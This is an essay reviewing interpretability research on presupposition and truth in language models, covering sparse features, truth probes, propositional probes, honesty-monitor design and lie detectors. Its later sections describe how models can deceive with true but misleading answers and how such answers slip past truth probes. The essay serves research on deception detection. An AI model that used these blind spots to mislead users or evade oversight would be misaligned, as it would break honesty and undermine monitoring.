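The published examples for given information have a similar weakness. One pair contrasts "Have you seen the blue notebook anywhere?" with an ungrammatical version that omits "the". Another changes "That customer" to "A customer". A feature that detected only the words "the" and "that" would fit both pairs.

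Better pairs would only partly help with factives, because changing "knows" to "thinks" also changes whether the speaker vouches for the clause.

Jing and colleagues report interventions on five features, none of them related to presupposition. They switched each feature on or off, and GPT-4o judged whether the corresponding phenomenon became more or less prominent in the model's text. As a control, they did the same with random features from the same layer.

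| Feature and layer | Switched on: more prominent | Random control | Switched off: less prominent | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, 8 | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% |
| Linking verbs, 18 | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% |
| Causality, 22 | 32% | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Simile, 26 | 72% | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| Politeness, 31 | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% |

Jing and colleagues ran 50 trials per feature, so a gap of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance. Only the politeness feature shows a larger gap in both directions, although they conclude that all the features have clear causal effects. A feature for factives could therefore match factive sentences well and still have little effect on what the model writes.

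### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Using a name normally presupposes that its bearer exists. Someone who asks "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" takes for granted that there is such a player. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't.

"Do I Know This Entity?" tested sparse features on names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Each feature's score was the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find general features, the paper ranked each by its lowest score across the four kinds of name. The best features were in the middle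 layers, with scores levelling off around layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. One of them was active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan".

These features also affect what the model does. On 100 questions about unknown names, switching on the unfamiliar-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. Changing the model's weights so that no component could write along the feature's direction made it decline much less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Switching on the feature also made some attention heads that normally retrieve facts about the name attend less to it, which suggests how the feature could keep the model from answering.

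The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the near-100% figure doesn't show how much the feature matters at its usual strength. As with the answerability directions of Lavi and colleagues, steering the model strongly towards declining may affect the wording of a reply more than the information behind it. The result of removing the direction from the weights is better evidence that the model normally uses it.

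But the feature tracks whether a name is familiar to the model, not whether the thing it names exists. Ferrando and colleagues checked 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unfamiliar-name features were active more often on them. A model would presumably treat "Sherlock Holmes" as familiar, although he never existed.

The experiment also does not separate presupposed from asserted existence. "There is a player called Wilson Brown" asserts that he exists, which the question about his birth presupposes. The feature may be equally active on his name in both sentences.

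Another of their features illustrates how a label can depend on which data a researcher examines. In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, the feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which suggests the label "uncertainty". In ordinary text, it was most active on passages about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

### Features that respond to particular words

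A feature labelled "presupposition" might respond only to the word "stop" or "again". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found this problem with features for reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. When they inserted a few words or short phrases associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning, 45–90% of the features activated.

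That range includes small increases in activation. When only large increases are counted, the range is 23–66% across the 14 combinations in their main results. For 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words, a language model wrote counterexamples, which were either texts without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The test was strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would fail. Ma and colleagues also note that information about reasoning may be spread over many features.

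They offer a mathematical reason to expect features of this kind. A word such as "wait" adds nearly the same direction to the hidden state each time, while reasoning takes many forms. In their simplified model, the penalty is on the sum of the activations, and the varied part of the signal has strength b and is spread over n directions. The expected share of that part's squared length that survives is at most

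√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√n/(2b).

If λ and b are both 1, at most 5.4% survives when n is 16 and less than 0.01% when n is 64, while the word's single direction is much easier to keep.

An SAE might likewise keep a feature for each presupposition trigger word and lose whatever the triggers share. But the derivation assumes an ideal set of directions, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does.

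### When one feature absorbs another's cases

A real presupposition feature could also be inactive on some of the clearest examples. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words starting with "s". It is active on most such words but not on "short", which activates its own feature.

The "short" feature had taken over the information about the first letter. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to a probe for words starting with "s" as the main feature's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount. Switching it off made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the feature.

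The penalty on active features causes absorption. Every occurrence of "short" starts with "s", so a single "short" feature can represent both facts and reconstruct the hidden state as well as two separate features would. Using one feature reduces the penalty from 2λ to λ. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not solve it.

Presupposition has the same structure. "She stopped smoking" always presupposes that she smoked, so an SAE could add the presupposition to a feature for "stopped" followed by "-ing". A general presupposition feature would then be inactive on "She stopped smoking", which is probably the sentence a researcher would try first.

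A probe avoids this problem because its training does not penalize active features. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tests on Gemma 2 2B, no SAE feature performed as well as a linear probe. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that ordinary SAEs captured concepts such as "the subject is 'actor'" less well than SAEs trained with labels for those concepts. A researcher who has labelled examples of presupposed content should probably start with a probe and then check which sparse features point in a similar direction.

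### Active features the output does not need

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studied how Pythia 70M chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". Some features were active on plural nouns, but changing those features had no effect on the verb.

Another feature strongly promoted plural verbs when researchers switched it on after phrases like "The dogs that the cat sees". In normal use, however, its activation followed the grammatical number of the embedded noun, "cat", rather than that of the subject, "dogs", so the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with the subject. Intervening on a feature can show that it is able to change the output, but researchers also have to check when it is active in normal use.

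Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that removing plural features from a plural subject led the model to choose singular verbs, but the corresponding singular features had less effect. They suggest that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. A model might likewise mark only backgrounded content, in which case there would be no feature for asserted content to find.

A model may also compensate for a missing feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested features that respond to just one word and its variants, in 208 layers across seven pairings of a model with a family of SAEs. In 178 of the layers, switching these features off lowered the model's score for their word significantly more than switching off control features did.

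The damage was often small. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, 96–98% of the words stayed within about twice their previous rank at the same layer, compared with 62–71% for the GemmaScope family on two Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how researchers trained the SAEs, but LlamaScope and GemmaScope cover different language models, which could also explain the gap. Gemma 3 1B allows a fairer comparison because two families of SAEs cover it, and the figures there were 91% and 68%. So if switching off a presupposition feature from one SAE changes nothing, it is worth trying another SAE before concluding that the model doesn't use the information.

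### A test with four sentences

Four sentences can separate the main explanations for a feature labelled "presupposition". Two contain the word "stopped" and two do not. In each pair, only one sentence presupposes that a woman used to smoke.

| What the feature detects | She stopped smoking. | She no longer smokes. | She stopped at a shop. | She used to smoke but doesn't now. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
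| The word "stopped" | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| "Stopped" followed by "-ing" | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Smoking, or having given it up | active | active | inactive | active |
| Past smoking as taken for granted | active | active | inactive | inactive |

Only the last pattern would indicate status. The first, second and fourth sentences all convey that she smoked in the past and doesn't now, so a feature that tracked whether this was true would be active on all three. The fourth sentence asserts the past smoking instead of presupposing it. It uses "doesn't now" because "no longer" would trigger a presupposition.

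The researcher should read the feature at the full stop, because the first and third sentences are still identical at "stopped".

All four sentences also presuppose that the hearer can identify "she", so a feature for presuppositions of any kind might be active on all of them. Replacing "She" with "Someone" would remove that presupposition. "Stopped at a shop" arguably presupposes that the person was already on the way somewhere, so weak activation on that sentence would not rule out a feature as a presupposition feature.

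Even the right pattern could be due to grammar, since the first two sentences have one clause and the fourth has two. The probe on side comments has the same problem. Adding "She hasn't stopped smoking" would help distinguish a feature for having given up, which should be inactive on that sentence, from a feature for the presupposition that she used to smoke, which should stay active.

The pattern should also hold for other triggers. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) gives the example "Jane returned to New York", which presupposes that she had been there before. "The jury returned a verdict" contains the same verb without that presupposition. The ten trigger types in Parrish and colleagues' corpus would provide more cases.

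*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar design on a much larger scale, with 32,000 prompts about verb agreement. Changing the subject from singular to plural changes the correct verb, while changing another noun does not. Features are chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another with different templates and words. A presupposition test needs the same separation, because some of the thousands of features will fit any four sentences by chance.

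The last step is to switch the feature off in the first two sentences and have the model continue the reply "No, she". Normally it would continue with "still smokes", which denies the main point. If the feature marks her past smoking as taken for granted, switching it off should make "never smoked" more likely. As in the patching experiments, switching off random features should not have the same effect, and the model should still answer "yes" when asked whether she used to smoke. Because the model can also draw on earlier words when it replies, the researcher should repeat the test with the feature's direction removed from the model's weights, as Ferrando and colleagues did for unfamiliar names.

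## Reading the truth of a clause that is not the main claim

A truth probe gives a whole sentence one score, but a sentence can convey several claims, some true and some false. In "Rome, the capital of France, lies on the Tiber", the main clause is true and the side comment is false. Anyone using such a probe to check a chatbot's honesty needs to know which claim the score reflects.

### How researchers build a truth probe

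The usual recipe has three steps:

1. Collect simple statements with known labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Paris is in Australia" (false).
2. Run each statement through the model and store the hidden state of its last token, usually the full stop, at one layer.
3. Fit a direction that separates the two groups, with logistic regression or the difference of means.

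Researchers use the last token because, in a left-to-right model, it is the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole statement. The signal comes from the model's training, not from the probe. When *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, the probes' AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

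Two studies from 2024 shaped the method. Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions carry over between topics and sentence structures. Bürger and colleagues explained why a probe trained on affirmative statements often fails on negated ones. They described two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when the statement contains "not". Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The probe's score is then roughly

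score = aτ + bτp,

where a and b measure how much the probe relies on each direction. For negated statements this equals (a − b)τ, so if b is larger than a, the probe ranks them backwards.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 it ranked nearly all the negated ones backwards. By the middle layers, it worked on both kinds. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-direction structure as a temporary stage in the model's processing.

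They also found that the direction changes with the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Probes trained on single facts failed on statements that require counting, such as a statement of how many of five listed cities are in Germany.

A model may also have more than one truth direction. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) found five perpendicular directions in Qwen2.5 7B, and removing any mixture of them switched the model's answers about true statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. Each probe worked on the other kinds but mostly failed when the model had changed its answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all the data worked in every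 case, so a general direction exists, but training on one kind of statement may not find it.

### Four sentences about Rome

The two claims about Rome can be true or false independently, which gives four sentences. The last three columns show the scores that different kinds of probe would give, from 0 for false to 1 for true.

| Sentence | Main clause | Side comment | Reads only the main clause | Requires everything to be true | Adds up the claims |
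|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, the capital of Italy, lies on the Tiber. | true | true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome, the capital of France, lies on the Tiber. | true | false | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Rome, the capital of Italy, lies on the Danube. | false | true | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Rome, the capital of France, lies on the Danube. | false | false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are arbitrary. The false river is the Danube rather than the Seine because the Seine flows through the capital of France, and a model might associate the two.

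Nearly all of Syrett and Koev's students rejected sentences in which only the side comment was false, as the probe that requires everything to be true would. That probe would detect the falsehood about France, which a probe that reads only the main clause would miss, but it would not show where the falsehood is.

Two comparisons distinguish the three possibilities. The score of the first sentence minus that of the second shows whether the side comment affects the score. If it does, the researcher can add the first and fourth scores and subtract the second and third. The result is 1 if the score is high only when every claim is true, and 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 + 0 = 0 if each claim adds to the score separately. This calculation should use the probe's raw score, w·h + b, because the sigmoid compresses high and low values and would distort the result.

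Word order also needs a control, because the main clause ends last in all four sentences and a probe that tracked only the most recent claim would appear to track the main clause. "The Tiber flows through Rome, the capital of France" puts the side comment last. A very low score for this sentence and a high score for the original would suggest that the probe tracks the most recent claim. A score only slightly below the original's would be ambiguous, since people also treat a side comment at the end of a sentence as closer to the main point.

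Nobody appears to have published this test as of December 2026. Davide and Collovà's probe for false premises comes close, but its prompts were questions, so they had no separate main claim whose truth could vary.

The usual training data can't show whether a probe tracks the truth of the main clause or of everything the sentence asserts, because the two labels are the same for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much such overlap can matter. In its experiment, models learned to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, so the true bit and the required answer were always the same on ally trials. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, which is almost perfectly backwards. In two other models that had not fully learned the game,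 probes trained in the same way scored 0.815 and 0.969.

Training on both kinds of trial gave an AUROC of 1.000 in all three models, although those probes were also trained on about twice as many examples. The same remedy would work here. A researcher could train one probe on the truth of the main clause and another on the truth of the side comment, using all four types of sentence. Both probes would have to work on other constructions to show that they don't just detect the truth of the first or second claim.

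### Statements joined by "and" and "or"

The nearest published tests use sentences in which both claims are main points. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts worked well on statements joining two facts with "and", such as one placing Paris in France and Dortmund in Germany. Bao and colleagues got above-chance results on both "and" and "or" statements, and did clearly better on "and" for three topics.

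This seems to favour the view that a probe's score reflects whether everything in the sentence is true, but a probe that responded to only half of each sentence could also pass, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Suppose the false "and" statements are split evenly between those where only the first claim is false, those where only the second is false, and those where both are false. A probe whose score depends only on whether the second claim is true would rank a true statement above two-thirds of these and tie it with the rest, so its AUROC would be 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.83.

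Even a perfect AUROC in both tests would not be conclusive, because a probe could achieve it by counting true claims, without distinguishing "and" from "or". Such a probe would give true "and" statements a score of 2 and false ones 0 or 1. It would give true "or" statements 1 or 2 and false ones 0. A better test would compare "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain" with the same sentence using "or". The "and" sentence is false and the "or" sentence is true, but the counting probe would give both a score of 1.

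### How earlier text shifts a truth reading

A false side comment could also affect the score indirectly, by changing how the model processes the words after it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar effect between sentences. The researchers gave models a school science question, some premises and a proposed answer, then applied truth probes to the answer. With one probe on Llama 2 7B, the average reading was 0.50 without premises. It rose to 0.78 when the premises supported the answer and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it.

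Irrelevant premises also moved the reading. Schouten and colleagues compared the two effects using the ratio

|reading with an irrelevant premise − reading with none| / |reading with the relevant premise − reading with none|.

If a relevant premise raises the reading from 0.50 to 0.70 and an irrelevant one raises it to 0.68, the ratio of the second increase to the first is 0.18/0.20, or 0.9. For the probe above, the ratio was 0.90 with unrelated premises and 1.04 with premises made of random characters. Training a probe on examples that included relevant premises lowered these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52.

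Schouten and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. In Llama 2 13B, moving a premise's hidden states towards "false" lowered the readings for answers that the premise supported, by up to about ten percentage points. The position of one claim along the direction therefore affects the reading of a later one. In another experiment, the prompt labelled each premise "correct" or "incorrect". This label mattered more in the later layers of the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B than in those of the base version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. Replacing the asserted premises with presupposed ones would test whether presupposing a claim has a stronger effect than asserting it.

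*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why even an unrelated falsehood might matter. If false statements tend to occur near other false statements in training text, a model can predict text better by tracking whether the current passage is reliable. In Llama 3 8B, the correct completion of a statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones.

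So "the capital of France" could lower the probe's score for "lies on the Tiber" even if the probe reads only the main clause. A researcher could measure this effect by splitting the sentence into "Rome is the capital of France. It lies on the Tiber." and taking the probe's score at the second full stop. A similar drop would suggest that the false claim acts as context and that putting it in a side comment makes little difference.

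*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found that adding context also rotated the truth direction itself in four models. Context that contradicted what the model had learned rotated it more than context that agreed.

Readings can even reverse over a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to Gemma 3 27B. By the end, the probe's readings for questions on that topic had flipped, while those for general science questions stayed about the same. Checking a probe on general facts during a long conversation would therefore not show that it still works on the topic under discussion.

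### Reading more than the last token

The full stop may be the wrong place to probe for the truth of a claim made earlier in the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers have no good reason to assume that the model carries the whole truth signal to the last token. Applying an ordinary probe to every token doesn't work, because the probe gives confident readings for words such as "the" and "city" before the sentence has claimed anything.

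Their alternative, sAwMIL, learns which tokens to use. It starts with labels for whole statements and assumes that at least one token in a statement labelled "true" carries a "true" signal. An initial classifier finds the highest-scoring tokens. The method keeps those in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a second classifier on them. It repeats this for "false" and for "neither", a label for statements about invented things, then combines the three results.

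Across 16 models, sAwMIL transferred to new topics better than probes trained on the last token. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. This could help with the Rome sentence, where the "false" classifier could give a high score at "France" and the "true" classifier at "Tiber". The score at "France" would not depend on the river, which the model has not yet processed at that point. The last step of sAwMIL would merge these scores into one label for the sentence, so a researcher would have to keep the scores for each token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested only statements with a single relation and list sentences with several facts as an open question.

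Yu and colleagues found that interventions worked best at the last token, which seems to conflict with this argument. But they tested only the last five positions of prompts that the model was about to answer with "Yes" or "No", and the best position for changing that answer may not be the best one for reading whether each claim is true.

### Extracting separate facts

Propositional probes go further and produce a list of facts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built them for Tulu 2 13B, using texts about two people and their countries, jobs and favourite foods. For "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the method works like this:

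1. Separate probes check every token for names, countries, jobs and foods. They find "Alice", "Laos", "Bob" and "Peru".
2. A similarity measure compares the hidden state of each country with that of each name. It uses only the part of the hidden state that links a person to an attribute, which is similar for "Alice" and "Laos" but not for "Bob" and "Laos".
3. Each country goes with the most similar name, giving LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

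The researchers trained the probes on simple sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They scored each list of facts by dividing the number of facts it shared with the correct list by the number of different facts in the two lists combined. If each list has six facts and they share five, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. The probes came within 10% of the results from prompting the model for the facts.

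They also stayed more accurate than the model's answers when a malicious instruction, a hidden trigger from training or gender bias distorted those answers. The hidden states can therefore represent the text correctly even when the output is wrong.

But a propositional probe extracts what a text conveys, not whether it is true. If a text says Alice lives in Peru, the correct output is LivesIn(Alice, Peru), even if she lives elsewhere. The output also doesn't mark which fact is the main point. "Alice, who lives in Laos, works as a nurse" and "Alice, who works as a nurse, lives in Laos" should produce the same two facts. The method also needs a word for each part of a fact, and many presuppositions don't have one for every part.

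### What an honesty monitor would need

Suppose a backup ran without a break from midnight to 6 a.m., and a chatbot with access to the log reports, "The backup resumed at 3 a.m." A monitor would need a list of the propositions this reply conveys, a truth reading for each, and a marker of which ones the reply asserts:

| Proposition | Status | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| The backup had started before 3 a.m. | presupposed | true |
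| It had stopped and was not running just before 3 a.m. | presupposed | false |
| It was running from 3 a.m. | asserted | true |

A probe that reads only the asserted content would classify the reply as true, although someone who believes it may waste time looking for the cause of an interruption that never happened. A probe that tests whether everything in the reply is true would flag it but wouldn't show which part is false. The obvious correction, "The backup did not resume at 3 a.m.", would be worse than the original reply because it keeps the false presupposition and suggests that the backup stayed off. To correct the reply properly, a system has to detect that the false part is presupposed and deny it directly, as in "The backup never stopped."

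Even making the list is difficult. In "The backup resumed at 3 a.m.", no word stands for the interruption alone, so neither a propositional probe nor a reading at "resumed" would isolate it. A language model could write out the propositions instead. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) includes prompts for turning a reply into claims that make sense on their own. But the backup sentence already makes sense on its own, so a monitor would need a further instruction to list what the sentence presupposes.

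The monitor could then give the model the log followed by "The backup stopped before 3 a.m." and apply a truth probe to that sentence. This would measure how the model represents the claim when reading it, which may differ from how it represented the claim while writing the reply. The probe's output would also have to reflect what is in the log, and the experiments by Schouten and colleagues suggest that irrelevant lines in the log could shift that output.

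A second model could also derive the marker from the text by negating the reply and checking which propositions still follow. Models without training on inference did badly at this in the unicorn experiments, so the monitor would need a model with that training. A marker inside the original model would be more informative if it showed what that model was treating as shared knowledge when it wrote the reply.

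Whoever trains the monitor also has to decide how to label such a reply. *Telling FIBS* (2026) labels text untruthful if any claim in it contradicts what the conversation clearly establishes, but labels an answer truthful if it misleads without asserting anything false. The backup reply could fall under either rule, depending on whether a presupposition counts as a claim. The user's question matters too, because the chatbot failed to correct a mistake if the user asked, "When did the backup resume?", but introduced the mistake itself if the user asked, "What happened overnight?"

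Checking every proposition also makes false alarms more likely. A reply of ten sentences that each convey four propositions requires 40 readings. If each true proposition has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a completely accurate reply has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of setting off at least one. Keeping that chance at 5% would require an error rate of about 0.13% per proposition.

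## Lie detectors and misleading answers that contain no false statement

Lying is usually defined as asserting something one believes to be false. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* describes this part of the definition as widely accepted and reviews disputes about the rest, such as whether the speaker must intend to deceive. But people can also create false beliefs without lying. Many detectors that read a model's hidden states look for statements the model represents as false, so they may miss this kind of deception.

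A well-known example comes from Bronston v. United States, which Berger (2026) discusses in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but Bronston had also had personal accounts in Swiss banks. Listeners who assumed he was being cooperative would infer that he had never had a personal account, because otherwise he would have mentioned it. This kind of inference is called an implicature.

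Bronston could have created the same false belief with a presupposition, for instance by saying, "I regret that I never opened one." This asserts his regret and takes for granted that he never opened an account. He could have added "and I had one too" to his real answer without contradicting himself, but not to this one, because it commits him to the false claim that he never opened an account.

### Can a question be a lie?

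The philosopher Andreas Stokke holds that speakers can mislead with a false presupposition but can't lie with one. On his definition, a speaker tells a lie when some proposition p meets three conditions:

1. the speaker says p to the hearer,
2. the speaker proposes to add p to the common ground, and
3. the speaker believes p to be false.

A presupposition fails the first condition, because Stokke doesn't count it as part of what the speaker says.

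Viebahn (2020), in *Lying with presuppositions*, disagrees and uses questions as test cases. Harry knows that his friend John has no car, but he asks Rosa, "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" Nothing else in the question could be the lie, so if Harry is lying, he is lying through the presupposition that John owns a Mercedes. Viebahn gives several reasons to think he is. One is that "John owns a Mercedes. Did you know that?" conveys the same information in nearly the same way and is plainly a lie. Another is that Harry can't sincerely defend himself by saying he never claimed John had a Mercedes, whereas Bronston could point out that he had talked only about the company.

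Most people agree with Viebahn about such cases. In one of the experiments in *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021), 214 people read short stories and judged whether a character had lied. Half answered only that question, and the other half also judged whether the character had misled or deceived someone. Each figure below is an average over four stories.

| What the character did | Called it a lie: asked only about lying | Called it a lie: also asked about misleading and deceiving |
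|---|---|---|
| Asked a question with a false presupposition | 93% | 92% |
| Conveyed a falsehood by implicature | 50% | 39% |
| Deceived by behaviour, such as pretending to leave on a trip | 44% | 35% |

In another experiment, 180 people rated from 1 to 7 how clearly the speaker had lied. The average was 6.2 when the speaker presupposed the falsehood in a question and 6.8 when the speaker stated it outright.

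The gap between presuppositions and implicatures is less certain than it looks in the table, because the two groups of stories were about different things. The share of people who called an implicature a lie ranged from 27% to 69%, depending on the story. In *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer gave 400 people 14 stories with deceptive implicatures, and ten of them counted as lies. A better comparison would use one story and change only whether the speaker presupposes or implicates the falsehood.

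The Mercedes question also may not put the falsehood in the background. People usually ask "Did you know that ...?" to pass on news, much as "Henry discovered that she had a job interview" can be a way of reporting the interview. They may be calling the question a lie because the presupposition is, in practice, its main point. Another of the stories avoids this problem. A childless man asks a stranger, "Could you spare one pound for my ill son?" The main point is the request, yet 97% of people who judged only whether he lied said that he did.

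But not every false presupposition is a lie. In an example from Stalnaker, someone refers to Mary's partner as "her husband", although they aren't married, just because the other person has done so and correcting it would divert the conversation. Viebahn therefore replaces "says" in the definition of lying with "commits to". Harry commits himself to the claim that John owns a Mercedes, while a speaker who goes along with an existing assumption may not be committing to anything. This fits Wiegmann and colleagues' finding that people were more likely to call an implicature a lie if they thought the speaker was committed to it. Meibauer, in *On commitment to untruthful implicatures*, argues for a definition broad enough to include both implicatures and presuppositions.

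### Assertion as a commitment

Moore's paradox offers a way to test whether language models treat assertion as a commitment. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies that the speaker believes it. Reading "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet doesn't imply that the reader believes it.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether sentences of this kind made sense. Like people, the models generally accepted them less often than ordinary sentences but more often than contradictions such as "It is raining, but it isn't". In a version where the speaker was reading the first half aloud and adding a comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. The same change of context raised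 acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

So these models' judgements distinguish asserting something from reading it aloud. But the models may be recalling a famous puzzle, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time when they reasoned in writing. When Zheng and colleagues had the models choose what a speaker would say in various situations, the choices didn't match the models' own judgements about which speakers could have said the sentence.

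The same test could be extended to presuppositions. "My brother is at the station, but I don't believe that I have a brother" sounds as absurd as Moore's sentence. But a speaker can disavow an implicature without absurdity. "The company had an account in Zurich, but I don't believe it was the only one" makes sense, although the first half alone would suggest that it was. If models followed this pattern, they would be grouping presuppositions with assertions, as Viebahn's definition does. Zheng and colleagues studied only asserted content, and only what models write, not their hidden states.

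### Ninety-seven questions with a misleading answer

Berger's experiments test whether probes detect answers that mislead without being false. Each of 97 questions has an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one. For "What is the diet of a hippopotamus?", the honest answer is that it is a herbivore, and the false one is that it is a carnivore. The misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras, which is true but suggests that hippos hunt.

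Berger first told three small models to deceive without lying and had them pick an answer from a list. Gemma 2 9B picked the misleading answer for 50 of the 97 questions, Llama 3.1 8B for 34 and Mistral 7B for 16. Guessing would give about 32. With two worked examples in the prompt, Gemma's count rose to 74, Llama's to 67 and Mistral's to 22. Gemma and Llama could therefore recognise a true but misleading answer, although picking one from a list is easier than inventing one.

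Berger then built a truth probe for each model:

1. Run 6,217 true and false statements through the model and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a separate classifier on each head's output, and keep the ten heads whose classifiers are most accurate on other statements.
3. Train the final classifier on the outputs of those ten heads together.

One version of the probe trained on bare statements, and the other trained on short dialogues in which each statement answered a question. Berger tested each version on answers in the format it had trained on. The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of answer.

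| | Misleading | False | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statements | 54% | 84% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogues | 74% | 84% | 7% |
| Gemma, bare statements | 47% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogues | 64% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral, bare statements | 57% | 79% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogues | 82% | 65% | 19% |

With bare statements, the probes flagged lies significantly more often than misleading answers in all three models, but with dialogues they did so only in Gemma. Berger concludes that ordinary truth probes have a blind spot for deception without lying, and that training on dialogues reduces this blind spot.

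This conclusion does not fully explain the results for bare statements. Without the question about hippos, the sentence about African predators is true and not misleading. A probe that detected only falsehood should flag such sentences about as often as honest answers, but the probes flagged them two to three times as often, so they were picking up something else as well. Berger wrote the misleading answers by hand, and they may simply look less like the statements in the training data. The 47–57% therefore represents false alarms rather than partial success at detecting deception, because the flagged sentences were true and had no context that made them misleading.

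### Deception, or an answer that misses the question?

The dialogue probes had access to the question, so they could in principle detect that an answer misleads. Berger suggests that they may pick up deceptiveness or the reply's purpose as well as truth.

A simpler explanation is that the detectors pick up a mismatch between the reply and the answer the model predicts. In the training dialogues, every true statement answered its question correctly and every false one answered it wrongly, so a probe could separate the two by checking whether the reply contains the predicted answer. For the question about hippos, the predicted answer is something like "plants". Neither "The hippopotamus is a carnivore" nor a remark about African predators matches it.

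Mistral's results fit this explanation slightly better. Its dialogue probe flagged 82% of misleading answers but only 65% of lies. A lie has the form of an answer to the question, while many of the misleading replies change the subject. If the probe were detecting deceptiveness, it probably wouldn't flag lies less often. But this probe correctly classified only 61% of ordinary true and false statements, so its results are weak evidence.

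Adding a fourth answer that is true, off the subject and harmless, such as "Hippos spend much of the day in water," could help decide between the explanations. A person who asked about diet would notice that the reply didn't answer the question but wouldn't come away with a false belief. If the probes flagged such replies as often as the misleading ones, they would be detecting failures to answer the question, and a monitor that used them would raise an alarm whenever a chatbot was evasive or misunderstood the user. It would also help to test the dialogues with the probe trained on bare statements, because Berger changed the training and test formats together.

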